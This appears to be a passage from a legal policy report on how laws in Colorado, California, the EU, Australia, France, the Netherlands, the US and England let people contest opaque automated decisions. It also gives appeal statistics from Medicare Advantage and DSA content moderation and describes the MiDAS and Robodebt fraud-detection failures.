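In Colorado, the bank would first give the applicant a general notice, which it can post publicly, that it uses such a system. If it refuses her, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, explain her rights, and tell her how to get more information. That information includes the name and developer of the system and the types and sources of personal data it used. She can have inaccurate data corrected, though not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the bank must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

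Under the act, the bank chooses the reviewer, but the reviewer must be trained and have the authority to override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence and not simply rely on the system's output. A review like that would be valuable to the woman with the namesake.

The act partly or wholly exempts several groups of organisations. Insurers that comply with a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying with the act. Most of it does not apply to health-care bodies covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers. The act also excludes fraud-prevention systems, which leaves a large gap for people whose bank or benefits office wrongly suspects them of fraud.

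Enforcement may be the act's greatest weakness. Only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure and review duties, and people get no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if that seems possible. For the financial year 2026–27, the legislature provided $46,190 for this work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. If the bank ignored our applicant's request for a review, she could report it, but her chance of a remedy would depend on whether a very small staff took up the case.

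### Discipline and dismissal

California has gone further for workers whose employers rely on software to discipline or dismiss them. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026. The state's federation of labour unions sponsored the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of the compliance costs and possible penalties. The law applies from 1 July 2027.

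*SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the decision. If the human cannot do so, or finds that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output. The employer must give the employee a separate written notice with the decision, naming someone to contact. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

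However, the act does not give her an appeal. The human check happens before she hears of the decision, so she has no part in the check. It can also be weak, because the manager may check the output against the same data that produced it. Suppose a faulty scanner in a warehouse records long idle periods for a woman who was working the whole time. A manager who compares her productivity score with the scanner's records will find that they match.

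The act helps her more once a case begins. If someone shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on human review and notice. This shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer, which none of the other laws considered here does. The state's Labor Commissioner can also order temporary relief to keep things as they are during an investigation, which might let a worker keep her job in the meantime. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers by the law firm CDF Labor Law, says the available remedies include reinstatement. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation.

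The burden shifts because the employer used a system, whether or not anyone could understand it, but only in cases that the commissioner or a public prosecutor brings. Lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves. They also replaced "worker" with "employee" in most of the bill and took out most references to "deactivation", the usual term for blocking a driver's account. The bill might therefore not protect someone in the Uber drivers' position if the law classes her as a contractor.

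Unions can waive the act's protections in a collective agreement if the agreement does so explicitly and protects workers from management by algorithm in some other way. Certain aviation and defence work is also exempt where federal law or a federal contract requires the system.

### Explanations and notices without a challenge

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people demand an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on output from a "high-risk" AI system, even if a human makes the final decision. High-risk systems include many of those used for credit scoring, recruitment, education and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision clearly and meaningfully.

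This article entitles her only to an explanation, not to a reviewer or a new decision. To contest the decision, she has to take the explanation to a regulator or court, or use it in a challenge under the GDPR. The article doesn't cover AI systems that help run critical infrastructure, and other laws can make further exceptions. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

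Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, which suggests that its own date still stands. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in that chapter, so people may find it hard to rely on the right before the end of 2027.

Australia's new duty is weaker still. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must list in their privacy policies the kinds of automated decisions they make and the kinds of personal information used. The duty covers a decision if a computer program uses personal information to make it, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and if the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

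An Australian applicant could learn from this that her bank uses software to assess loans, but not that it had used the software on her own application. The new duty also gives her no right to a review. Of the seven things she needs, this part of the law provides only the first, notice, and only in a general form.

### How opacity gets in anyway

None of these laws gives people more power to contest a decision when they cannot understand it. Still, opacity matters in a few places. Some of the laws' definitions exclude the simplest tools. According to the preamble to the AI Act, the act should not cover systems that only follow rules written by people, so Article 86 would probably not cover a points table drawn up by hand but would cover a learned model. Colorado's law excludes calculators, databases and some spreadsheets.

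This resembles a scaling rule with two steps, and it has the weaknesses of any measure based only on the type of system. If a case like *Barry v. Lyon*, with its faulty database of wanted felons, arose under a law like Colorado's, lawyers might have to argue about whether the agency had used a database or a system that classified people. A secret points table may also fall outside Article 86, even though the applicant can't see it.

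Colorado requires the human reviewer to have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the output. With a points table, the bank can meet this requirement in a minute, but with the learned model it may be unable to meet it at all. The bank might then have to switch to a model it understands better, which would be good for borrowers. Or it might argue that a review meeting the act's standard is not commercially reasonable for this model. If that argument succeeded, the model's opacity would leave the applicant with less power to contest the decision.

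Secrecy can also put her at a disadvantage. Colorado lets a bank withhold trade secrets if it tells her it has done so, and the bank has to pass on details about a system only if the developer has supplied them. The law gives her nothing to make up for the missing information, such as a lighter burden of proof or a more independent reviewer.

The table sets out what switches each right on.

| Law | Part played by software | What is at stake | What the person can demand | Applies from |
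|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decides alone, or produces a score on which another body draws strongly | Legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention and a challenge, if a contract or consent permits the automation | May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Decides without meaningful human involvement | Legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention and a challenge | February 2026 |
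| EU AI Act, Article 86 | High-risk AI supplies output for the decision | Significant effects that the person considers harmful | An explanation | August 2026 on paper, perhaps December 2027 in practice |
| Australian Privacy Act | Makes the decision or contributes directly and substantially | Significant effect on rights or interests | Nothing individual, only a general disclosure | 10 December 2026 |
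| Colorado SB 26-189 | Materially influences the decision | Adverse outcome in one of seven areas of life | Correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Loans, housing, education, work or health care | An opt-out or a human appeal, as the business chooses | 1 January 2027 |
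| California SB 947 | Employer relies on it primarily | Discipline or dismissal | Notice and a description of the data, after a human check | 1 July 2027 |

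## Where has opacity already changed the rules of challenge?

Most laws on automated decisions give people the same rights whether or not anyone understands the system. But in a few places, courts and legislatures have changed what a decision maker may do or must prove because somebody could not see how a result was reached. Some have banned the system, some have ordered more disclosure, and some have shifted the burden of proof. Courts in Wisconsin and England, however, largely left the risk with the person who could not see how the system worked.

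### A French ban on algorithms that rewrite their own rules

In 2018 the French parliament passed a law that let public bodies make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators asked the constitutional court to strike it down. They argued that some algorithms revise their own rules as they learn, so an agency using one would not know which rules it had applied.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld this part of the law because of its safeguards, which the judges interpreted strictly. An agency must state in its decision that it used an algorithm, and must describe the algorithm's main features to the person if she asks. The judges concluded that an agency may not base a decision on an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. The person must also be able to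 appeal to the agency, which then has to decide without relying only on the algorithm. The agency may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, in decisions based on an algorithm alone.

The last safeguard requires the operator to control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form she can understand, how it was applied to her. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the operator's control and validation therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision.

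Suppose our bank were a French benefits agency. It could base a decision solely on the published points table, but not if the table were a protected secret. The express ban on models that revise their own rules might not apply to the learned model, because many models stop learning when their developers put them into use. But the agency would still have to explain in detail how the model had treated the applicant, and the model's developers say they can't. So the agency probably could not base a decision solely on the learned model either, although the judges did not discuss a model of that kind.

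Opacity usually makes a decision harder to challenge, but this rule lets the applicant object that the agency can't explain its decision, even if she knows nothing about the model. But the rule applies only if the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision. The agency could avoid the rule by keeping the learned model and having an official consider its score alongside other evidence, even if the official understood the score no better than the applicant did.

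### Flagged at the airport

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send passenger records to national police units. The units check the records against databases and a set of criteria to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human-rights group challenged Belgium's version of these rules, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

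In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but narrowed it considerably. It held that the directive's requirement for "pre-determined" criteria excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the court added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger, which would deprive her of her right to an effective remedy in court.

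The court's two reasons exclude different sets of systems. A neural network that has stopped learning has fixed weights, so its criteria are in a sense pre-determined, but a passenger may still be unable to find out why it flagged her. A points table that adjusted its own points every week would break the rule against unreviewed changes, even though anybody could read it. Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the exact scope of the prohibition debatable. If the ban rests on the right to a remedy, it should cover the fixed network as well.

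The court also gave passengers some access to the systems that remain lawful. A passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue, although the authorities need not show her the criteria at that point. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine them, and so must she, unless state security is at risk. Officials must also review each match themselves before anyone acts on it. In 2018 and 2019, such reviews found that at least five out of six people the systems picked out had been matched wrongly.

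### A fraud detector the judges could not inspect

The Dutch government used a system, SyRI, to combine records from different agencies and flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. It kept the risk model secret because people who knew the indicators might change their behaviour to avoid detection, and it did not tell people when SyRI had flagged them. Civil-rights groups sued. They suspected the system used self-learning techniques, which the government denied.

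The Hague District Court held in *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020) that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government had not shown the judges the model, so they could not settle a dispute about how it worked. Nobody had to prove that SyRI had flagged the wrong people. The government's secrecy was a large part of why it lost, and the ruling helped everyone the system might have flagged, including people who would never have known they had something to challenge.

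A newer Dutch statute covers partnerships that pool data for purposes such as fighting organised crime or tracing hidden assets. According to *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), it bars these partnerships from using algorithms, particularly self-learning ones, if nobody can trace and verify the results. This wording would also cover a neural network that had stopped learning but that nobody could follow. Dutch public bodies in general have only guidelines, which advise against algorithms too complex to explain reasonably, but an agency may depart from this advice if it gives its reasons.

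### Complexity is no excuse

These bans bind public authorities and their partners, so they do not help our applicant, whose dispute is with a bank. The ruling closest to her situation concerns an Austrian woman called CK in the court papers. A mobile phone company refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

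The bureau told CK her score and said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. This didn't help her much, especially as the score indicated very good credit. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that the bureau had not explained enough. The bureau sent her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act because it thought she had already received the information she was entitled to. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the bureau had to tell her.

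In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit bureau had applied to her data. The court based this largely on her right to contest an automated decision under the GDPR, since people cannot make full use of that right without understanding the reasons for the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from giving an explanation. By then, CK had been trying for more than five years to enforce a 2019 ruling she had won.

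The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must now give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A bank can therefore no longer withhold its points table just by calling it a secret, although a judge might let the applicant see only part of it.

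A bank owes an intelligible explanation whether it uses a table or a learned model. A learned model makes this duty harder to fulfil but does not increase it. The judges did not say whether a company must withdraw a refusal it can't explain. They suggested that the company could comply with the duty to explain by telling CK to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result. A bank can do this even with a model its developers don't understand, but the explanation has the usual limits of counterfactuals, especially if the bank chooses which changes to report.

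An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended more. The expert wanted CK to receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. She would also have received a list of the scores the bureau had calculated by the same rule in the year around hers, so that she could check whether its explanation was true. The CJEU did not require all of this. But the bureau's information contradicted the rating that had lost CK the contract, so an explanation she could not check would have been worth little. The court did at least say that the bureau had to explain the contradiction.

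### Farm permits and a black box

Dutch judges had already imposed a similar duty of disclosure in a dispute about nitrogen pollution. Livestock farms release ammonia, which adds nitrogen to the soil and damages some nature reserves. The government used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a farm would add and whether it needed a permit. An environmental group challenged the permits of six farms.

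Anyone could use AERIUS on a public website, and the government had published 190 fact sheets about it, but the group could not find out all the choices, data and assumptions behind its results. The country's highest general administrative court, the Raad van State, ruled on the problem in *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017). As Benhadi (2019) explains in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, the court said that the system is a "black box" to an outsider who cannot check the basis of a partly automated decision, and that the two sides may be in unequal positions when they go to court.

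To prevent this, the ministers responsible had to publish the choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and without being asked. Objectors could then have an expert assess them and give reasons for disputing them, and the judges could review the permits properly. Benhadi lists ten gaps that the court found and the ministers had to fill. For instance, the government had exempted projects that added less than 0.05 mol of nitrogen per hectare a year, but had not published the calculations behind the exemption. It had also assumed that certain percentages of farms would close, without showing where they came from.

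The same court had applied almost the same rule in 2015 to noise calculations for a ring road in Groningen. The minister argued that objectors could have made an appointment to look at the data. The judges replied that he should have supplied the data or at least told people where to find them. So the AERIUS duty came from ordinary principles about careful decisions and fair procedure, and it depends on what an objector can check rather than on whether the software is AI.

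A second AERIUS ruling, in 2018, limited the duty. According to Verboeket and van den Brink, an agency must disclose its choices about the data specific to a decision without being asked. It must provide the standard data, which the program uses for every case, only if someone says she needs them for her appeal, and she should specify which data where possible. This saves agencies a lot of work, but an objector who doesn't understand the program may not know what to request.

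An agency could publish all of a learned model's training data and assumptions, and a claimant might still not know why the model had refused her. Verboeket and van den Brink think the Dutch rulings require more than this technical transparency, and that agencies must be able to explain automated decisions to the people affected. If they are right, an agency that can't explain its model's decisions would fall short even if it published everything about the model.

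### Two American courts and a trade secret

Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with a statistical prediction. A private company calculated the scores and kept its method secret. Teachers could lose their jobs over poor scores, and their union sued.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed teachers to go to trial on their claim that using scores they could not verify denied them due process. The district had conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information they received. The teachers' expert also failed to reproduce the scores, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher would get. A mistyped number or a fault in the program could make a score wrong, and the teacher would have no way of knowing. Even a proven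 error was difficult to correct, because changing one teacher's score could alter the scores of others.

The judge did not think the company had to reveal its secrets. If a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it for such serious decisions. The district could then use a score to dismiss teachers only if they could check it. The case settled before trial, so no court made a final finding that the district had violated the teachers' rights. In the settlement, the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable.

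Wisconsin's Supreme Court had reached a different result a year earlier in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had cited a score from COMPAS, a program whose formula was secret, when sending Eric Loomis to prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy without knowing how the program calculated it. The court answered that he could check the information that went into it, which came from public records and his own answers. The sentencing judge had also relied on other evidence and said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

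Wisconsin courts could therefore keep using COMPAS, with restrictions. The score may not determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence. The report containing the score must also include a written warning to the judge that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders rather than individuals, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have questioned whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.

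The answer about checking the inputs was only partly right. Our applicant might confirm every entry that goes into a secret points table and still not notice that the bank had added up the points wrongly. The warning has a similar weakness, because a judge who reads it learns to be cautious but not how cautious to be. If the score suggests a 60% risk of reoffending, the judge can't tell whether the true figure is more likely to be 50% or 20%.

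There is a reasonable argument for treating the two cases differently, since a teacher could lose her job because of the score itself, while the Wisconsin judge had the rest of Loomis's file and could have ignored COMPAS. But this argument assumes that judges can disregard a score once they have seen it. Loomis got no new way to challenge the score, and later defendants got only the warning.

### Making the other side prove it

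The most direct way to help someone who cannot see how a decision was made is to require the other side to prove that the decision was right. The CJEU did this in 1989 for a pay system run by people. The Danish company Danfoss paid individual supplements for things like training and flexibility, but workers could not tell how it had applied these criteria to them. Men earned on average 6.85% more than women in the same pay grades. The court held that when a pay system completely lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that its practice is not discriminatory.

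A Danfoss worker could shift the burden of proof to her employer by showing a difference between men's and women's average pay, without explaining why her own supplement was small. This is a good model for challenges to opaque software, since outsiders can often compare results for different groups even if they cannot explain any single result. It also applies the same standard to human and automated decisions. But it works only for complaints about groups, so it would not have helped a man whose supplement was low because a manager had confused him with a colleague.

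The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends the idea to technology. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Suppose the software in an insulin pump gives a patient too large a dose. To get compensation, she normally has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Under Article 10, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if she satisfies two conditions:

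1. Even after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence, proving the point is excessively difficult for her, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity.
2. She shows that the point she cannot fully prove is likely to be true.

The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption. According to the directive's preamble, a court should consider whether the product uses complex technology such as machine learning. The patient has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove it. She also doesn't have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make her case harder. Requiring that explanation would exclude people who don't understand the system, and the law is meant to help them.

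Article 10 treats secrecy differently from complexity. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective. This rule suits our bank's secret table. The presumption about complexity, which suits the learned model, is for claimants who have received the evidence and still cannot prove their case. They must still show that their claim is likely, so the presumption does not help someone who only suspects an error.

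Our bank's applicant could not use either rule. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and data. It excludes property used only for work, and data used for work even some of the time. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not count by themselves, so the directive does not cover a refused loan, a rejected job application or a wrongly stopped benefit. It also provides compensation, not a new decision. It might help a patient whose condition worsened because hospital software gave her too low a priority, but she would have to sue whoever was responsible for the product.

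The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have come closer to helping people in these situations. It covered claims that someone's fault had caused harm through an AI system. The Commission gave discrimination by recruitment software as an example. If the claimant proved the fault and met some other conditions, the court could presume that the fault had caused the system's output. For most systems, the presumption would apply only if the court thought the causal link excessively difficult to prove. For high-risk systems, it would apply unless the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link.

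So when the stakes were higher, the defendant would have had to show that the case was not too opaque for the claimant. This would have combined stakes and opacity in a single rule more clearly than any of the laws described above. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Presuming that the computer is right

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who wanted to use a computer's records had to show that it had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, a law reform body, which considered it useless.

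The Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, which often showed money missing from branches when none was. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting. Horizon did not decide anyone's guilt, so the convictions were not automated decisions in the usual sense. But like our applicant, the accused knew the result was wrong and lacked the records that could have shown why. Those records belonged to the Post Office and to Fujitsu, which supplied the system.

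The presumption that a computer was reliable is weak on paper, because the prosecution has to prove reliability if the defendant produces some evidence that the computer may have been faulty. But opacity can prevent the defendant from finding that evidence. This makes a system that outsiders cannot inspect harder to challenge than one they can, whereas a rule that scaled with opacity would give people more power to challenge it.

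In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to properly investigate the reliability of its Horizon accounting system or disclose what it knew. The Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall in the accounts as a real loss and leaving the accused to show that no money was missing. In May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute. The presumption that computers work correctly was not the only cause of these injustices, since prosecutors already had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence. A different presumption might not have protected defendants from prosecutors who ignored that duty, but it would have forced the Post Office to produce some evidence that Horizon worked.

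From January to April 2025 the Ministry of Justice consulted on changing the presumption. Nearly every prosecution now involves some computer evidence, and it would be wasteful to prove the reliability of every phone that had sent a text message. The ministry therefore suggested leaving out routine material, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, and concentrating on evidence that software itself generates. Courts would then have to decide which software had to be proved reliable, much as courts applying Article 10 will have to decide when complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

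### Steps rather than a slope

Most of these rules set a threshold rather than making a person's power to contest grow gradually with opacity. The test for a French agency is whether it can explain its algorithm, and the test under Article 10 is whether a court finds proof excessively difficult. The explanation owed to CK has no such threshold, because every company that makes such decisions must give an explanation, however simple its system.

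The closest these laws come to a scale is a series of steps. Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant first gets access to evidence, and if the technology is still too complex for her to prove her case, the burden of proof may shift. Dutch rules, read together, form a longer series. An agency must publish the choices and data behind a decision and make the decision understandable, and certain partnerships may not use a system at all if nobody can trace its results. But nobody designed these rules as a single scale, and they don't all bind the same organisations.

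The SyRI case and Article 10 show that a legal rule can take account of opacity without measuring it exactly. The judges in the SyRI case did not need to know how complex the model was, because they could see that the government had given nobody the means to check it. Article 10 leaves the question to the court in each case and doesn't make the claimant prove how opaque the product is. But this means a manufacturer cannot be sure in advance how a court will classify its product, and two courts may disagree about similar products.

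The help also depends on who made the decision and what harm it did. Our applicant can demand an explanation from the bank if it automates its refusals, and she can ask a regulator or court to examine its claim of secrecy. If the bank were a French public agency, she could object to its using a system it couldn't explain. If its software had injured her, she might not have to prove exactly what was wrong with it. But under the rulings and laws described here, a borrower who is refused a loan still has to prove that the refusal was wrong, unless she can show something like the pattern of unequal treatment at Danfoss.

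## How often do people challenge automated decisions, and how often do they win?

Three numbers describe how a right to contest decisions works in practice: the share of adverse decisions that people challenge, the share of challenges that succeed, and the time a challenge takes. Two large sets of records, one from American health insurers and one from social media platforms in the EU, come close to providing all three. Both are incomplete, and success rates are easy to misread.

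### Treatment an insurer must approve first

Many older and disabled Americans get Medicare, their public health insurance, through private plans known as Medicare Advantage. These plans often require *prior authorization*, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before covering it. In 2024, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Only 11.5% of these refusals led to an appeal, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals therefore reversed about 9% of all refusals, at least in part.

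KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 67% of appeals succeeded in 2025. This isn't evidence of a decline, because the newer figure covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals for 2025, so there is no comparable figure for the share of refusals that people challenged. They also did not have to publish how long appeals took, and the median of about one day that they reported is for the first decision.

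Nobody outside the companies knows how many of these refusals came from software. KFF thinks first decisions are fast partly because insurers use artificial intelligence and electronic processing. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or refuse with such technology.

Appeal and reversal rates vary widely among insurers. In 2024, members of CVS Health plans or their doctors appealed 19.9% of refusals, compared with 1.6% at Kaiser. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed refusals, while Kaiser reversed 51.0%. A reversal may mean that the insurer was wrong, or only that the doctor had left out a document the first time.

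The rules of the appeal may also affect how often people win. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. A federal inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers review the first appeal more carefully. Two other American insurance markets have no automatic outside review, and their success rates in 2025 were lower, at 47% and 43%. Their patients and treatments also differ, so the comparison is rough. But an automatic second review can help patients even if they don't know why the insurer refused them.

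### Posts, videos and accounts

In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets people complain to an online platform that has removed their post or suspended their account. They can also take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body, largely at the platform's expense. People who reported someone else's post can use the same routes if the platform leaves it up.

Much of this moderation is automated. In August 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.7 billion decisions from the previous six months, and platforms had marked 42% of them as fully automated. But platforms don't all use that label in the same way. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found that TikTok marked 91% of its decisions in the second half of 2025 as fully automated, while Facebook marked none. Yet Meta's *Digital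 Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) attributes 81% of removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025 to automation. The share was 99% for spam and 11% for violence and incitement.

The share of decisions that people challenge is hard to determine for similar reasons. According to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally of the platforms' own reports, TikTok handled 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025. In the same period, it took 259 million actions on its own initiative under its rules, according to its report, or 169 million, according to the Commission's database. Complaints therefore equaled between 6% and 9% of actions. The share that people actually challenged may be lower, since some complaints probably came from people who wanted TikTok to remove something.

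Success rates depend on who decides and on what counts as a decision. The figures below come from that tally, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), and the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one of the out-of-court bodies.

| Who decided | Period | Challenges | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
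| Platforms themselves | First two years of the act | 165 million | 30% |
| Very large platforms themselves | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Out-of-court bodies, for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Out-of-court bodies, for very large platforms | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025 to March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |
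| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw content that the platform had removed | April 2025 to March 2026 | Nearly 600 | 52% |

The gap between 88% and 59% at Appeals Centre Europe comes from default decisions, which are made without examining the case. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and may decide for the user by default if it receives nothing within 30 days. It did this in 72% of its decisions. Defaults probably explain much of the 85% as well.

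A default works like a shifted burden of proof. The platform loses if it can't or won't show what it acted on, and the user doesn't have to know anything about the software. This is close to what a scaling rule would aim for, but these decisions don't bind the platforms. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report how often platforms handled content as another body, User Rights, had recommended. The rate was almost 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights.)

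People who challenge account suspensions do especially badly. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but by March 2026 it had seen the relevant content in fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post that had led to the suspension. The centre sided with the user in only 35% of the cases it could examine. Every week it hears from users who won by default and are frustrated with the result.

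The centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision, which is a long time for someone who earns a living from the account. Few people take their complaints that far. The very large platforms faced about 15,000 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, or one for every 3,000 complaints they had decided themselves. User Rights turned away nearly half the cases it received, often because the law did not cover them. Complaining can also be risky. In the same half-year, YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded.

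### Why a success rate is not an error rate

People who can see that something went wrong with a decision have more reason to challenge it, so the share of complaints that succeed is not a reliable measure of the error rate across all decisions. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* is mistaken to call this share the closest thing the act provides to a "self-graded error rate".

Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people and 500 of the refusals are mistakes. Of those 500 people, 200 appeal, as do 190 of the other 9,500. If the reviewers decide every appeal correctly, 200 of the 390 appeals succeed, or 51%, even though only 5% of the refusals were mistakes.

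A much worse bank could have the same appeals record. If 51% of all its refusals were wrong and 390 randomly chosen people appealed, about 200 would win. Someone who saw only the appeals could not tell the two banks apart.

Appeals reversed 9.3% of all Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024 and upheld 2.2%. Nobody appealed the rest, so even if every appeal reached the right answer, anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8% of the refusals could have been wrong. That range is nearly useless, and the only way to narrow it is to check some of the refusals that nobody appealed.

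TikTok's figures illustrate both the selection effect and the use of a lower limit. The company reports a *precision* of 97.6% for its automated moderation, which normally means that 97.6% of the items the software marks as violations are violations, and 2.4% are not. Yet TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that people complained about. Selection could explain most of that difference. But 46% of 15.4 million complaints is 7.1 million reversals, or 2.7% of the 259 million actions in TikTok's own report. That already exceeds 2.4%, before counting any mistakes that nobody complained about. The two figures therefore can't both describe the same mistakes in the same decisions. TikTok may measure precision on a different set of decisions, or it may reverse some correct decisions when people complain.

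### When the state checked its own fraud findings

Michigan later reviewed tens of thousands of automated decisions, so the error rate there doesn't depend on who appealed. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud, among other tasks. For nearly two years, the agency used MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and find them guilty without staff reviewing their cases.

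MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with records from employers and other sources. One of its methods spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, she would appear to have earned $500 a week throughout, and her truthful statement that she had no income would look like a lie.

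The system then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, in effect, whether she had intended to deceive the agency. It often went to an online account that she had stopped checking when her benefits ended. If she didn't answer within ten days, or chose the wrong answer, the software recorded that she had committed fraud. It didn't tell her what the suspicion was based on. The agency could demand the money back, plus interest and a penalty of four times the amount. She had 30 days to appeal before the agency could take money from her wages and tax refunds.

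After claimants sued, the agency reviewed its findings from this period. The software had decided 40,195 of the cases alone, and 85% of those findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. This difference doesn't establish that human review improves such decisions, since the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

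Claimants always had a right of appeal, but it didn't prevent about 34,000 false findings that the software made on its own. MiDAS followed rules that people had written, and none of it was too complex to explain. A claimant who learned that the agency had spread her earnings over the quarter could have refuted the charge with a few payslips, but claimants lacked notice that reached them, information about the charge, and enough time to reply.

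### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australia's Robodebt scheme used almost the same arithmetic. Welfare payments there depend on a person's income in each fortnight. From 2016, the welfare department's software compared the income people had reported with the yearly income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no better evidence, the software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

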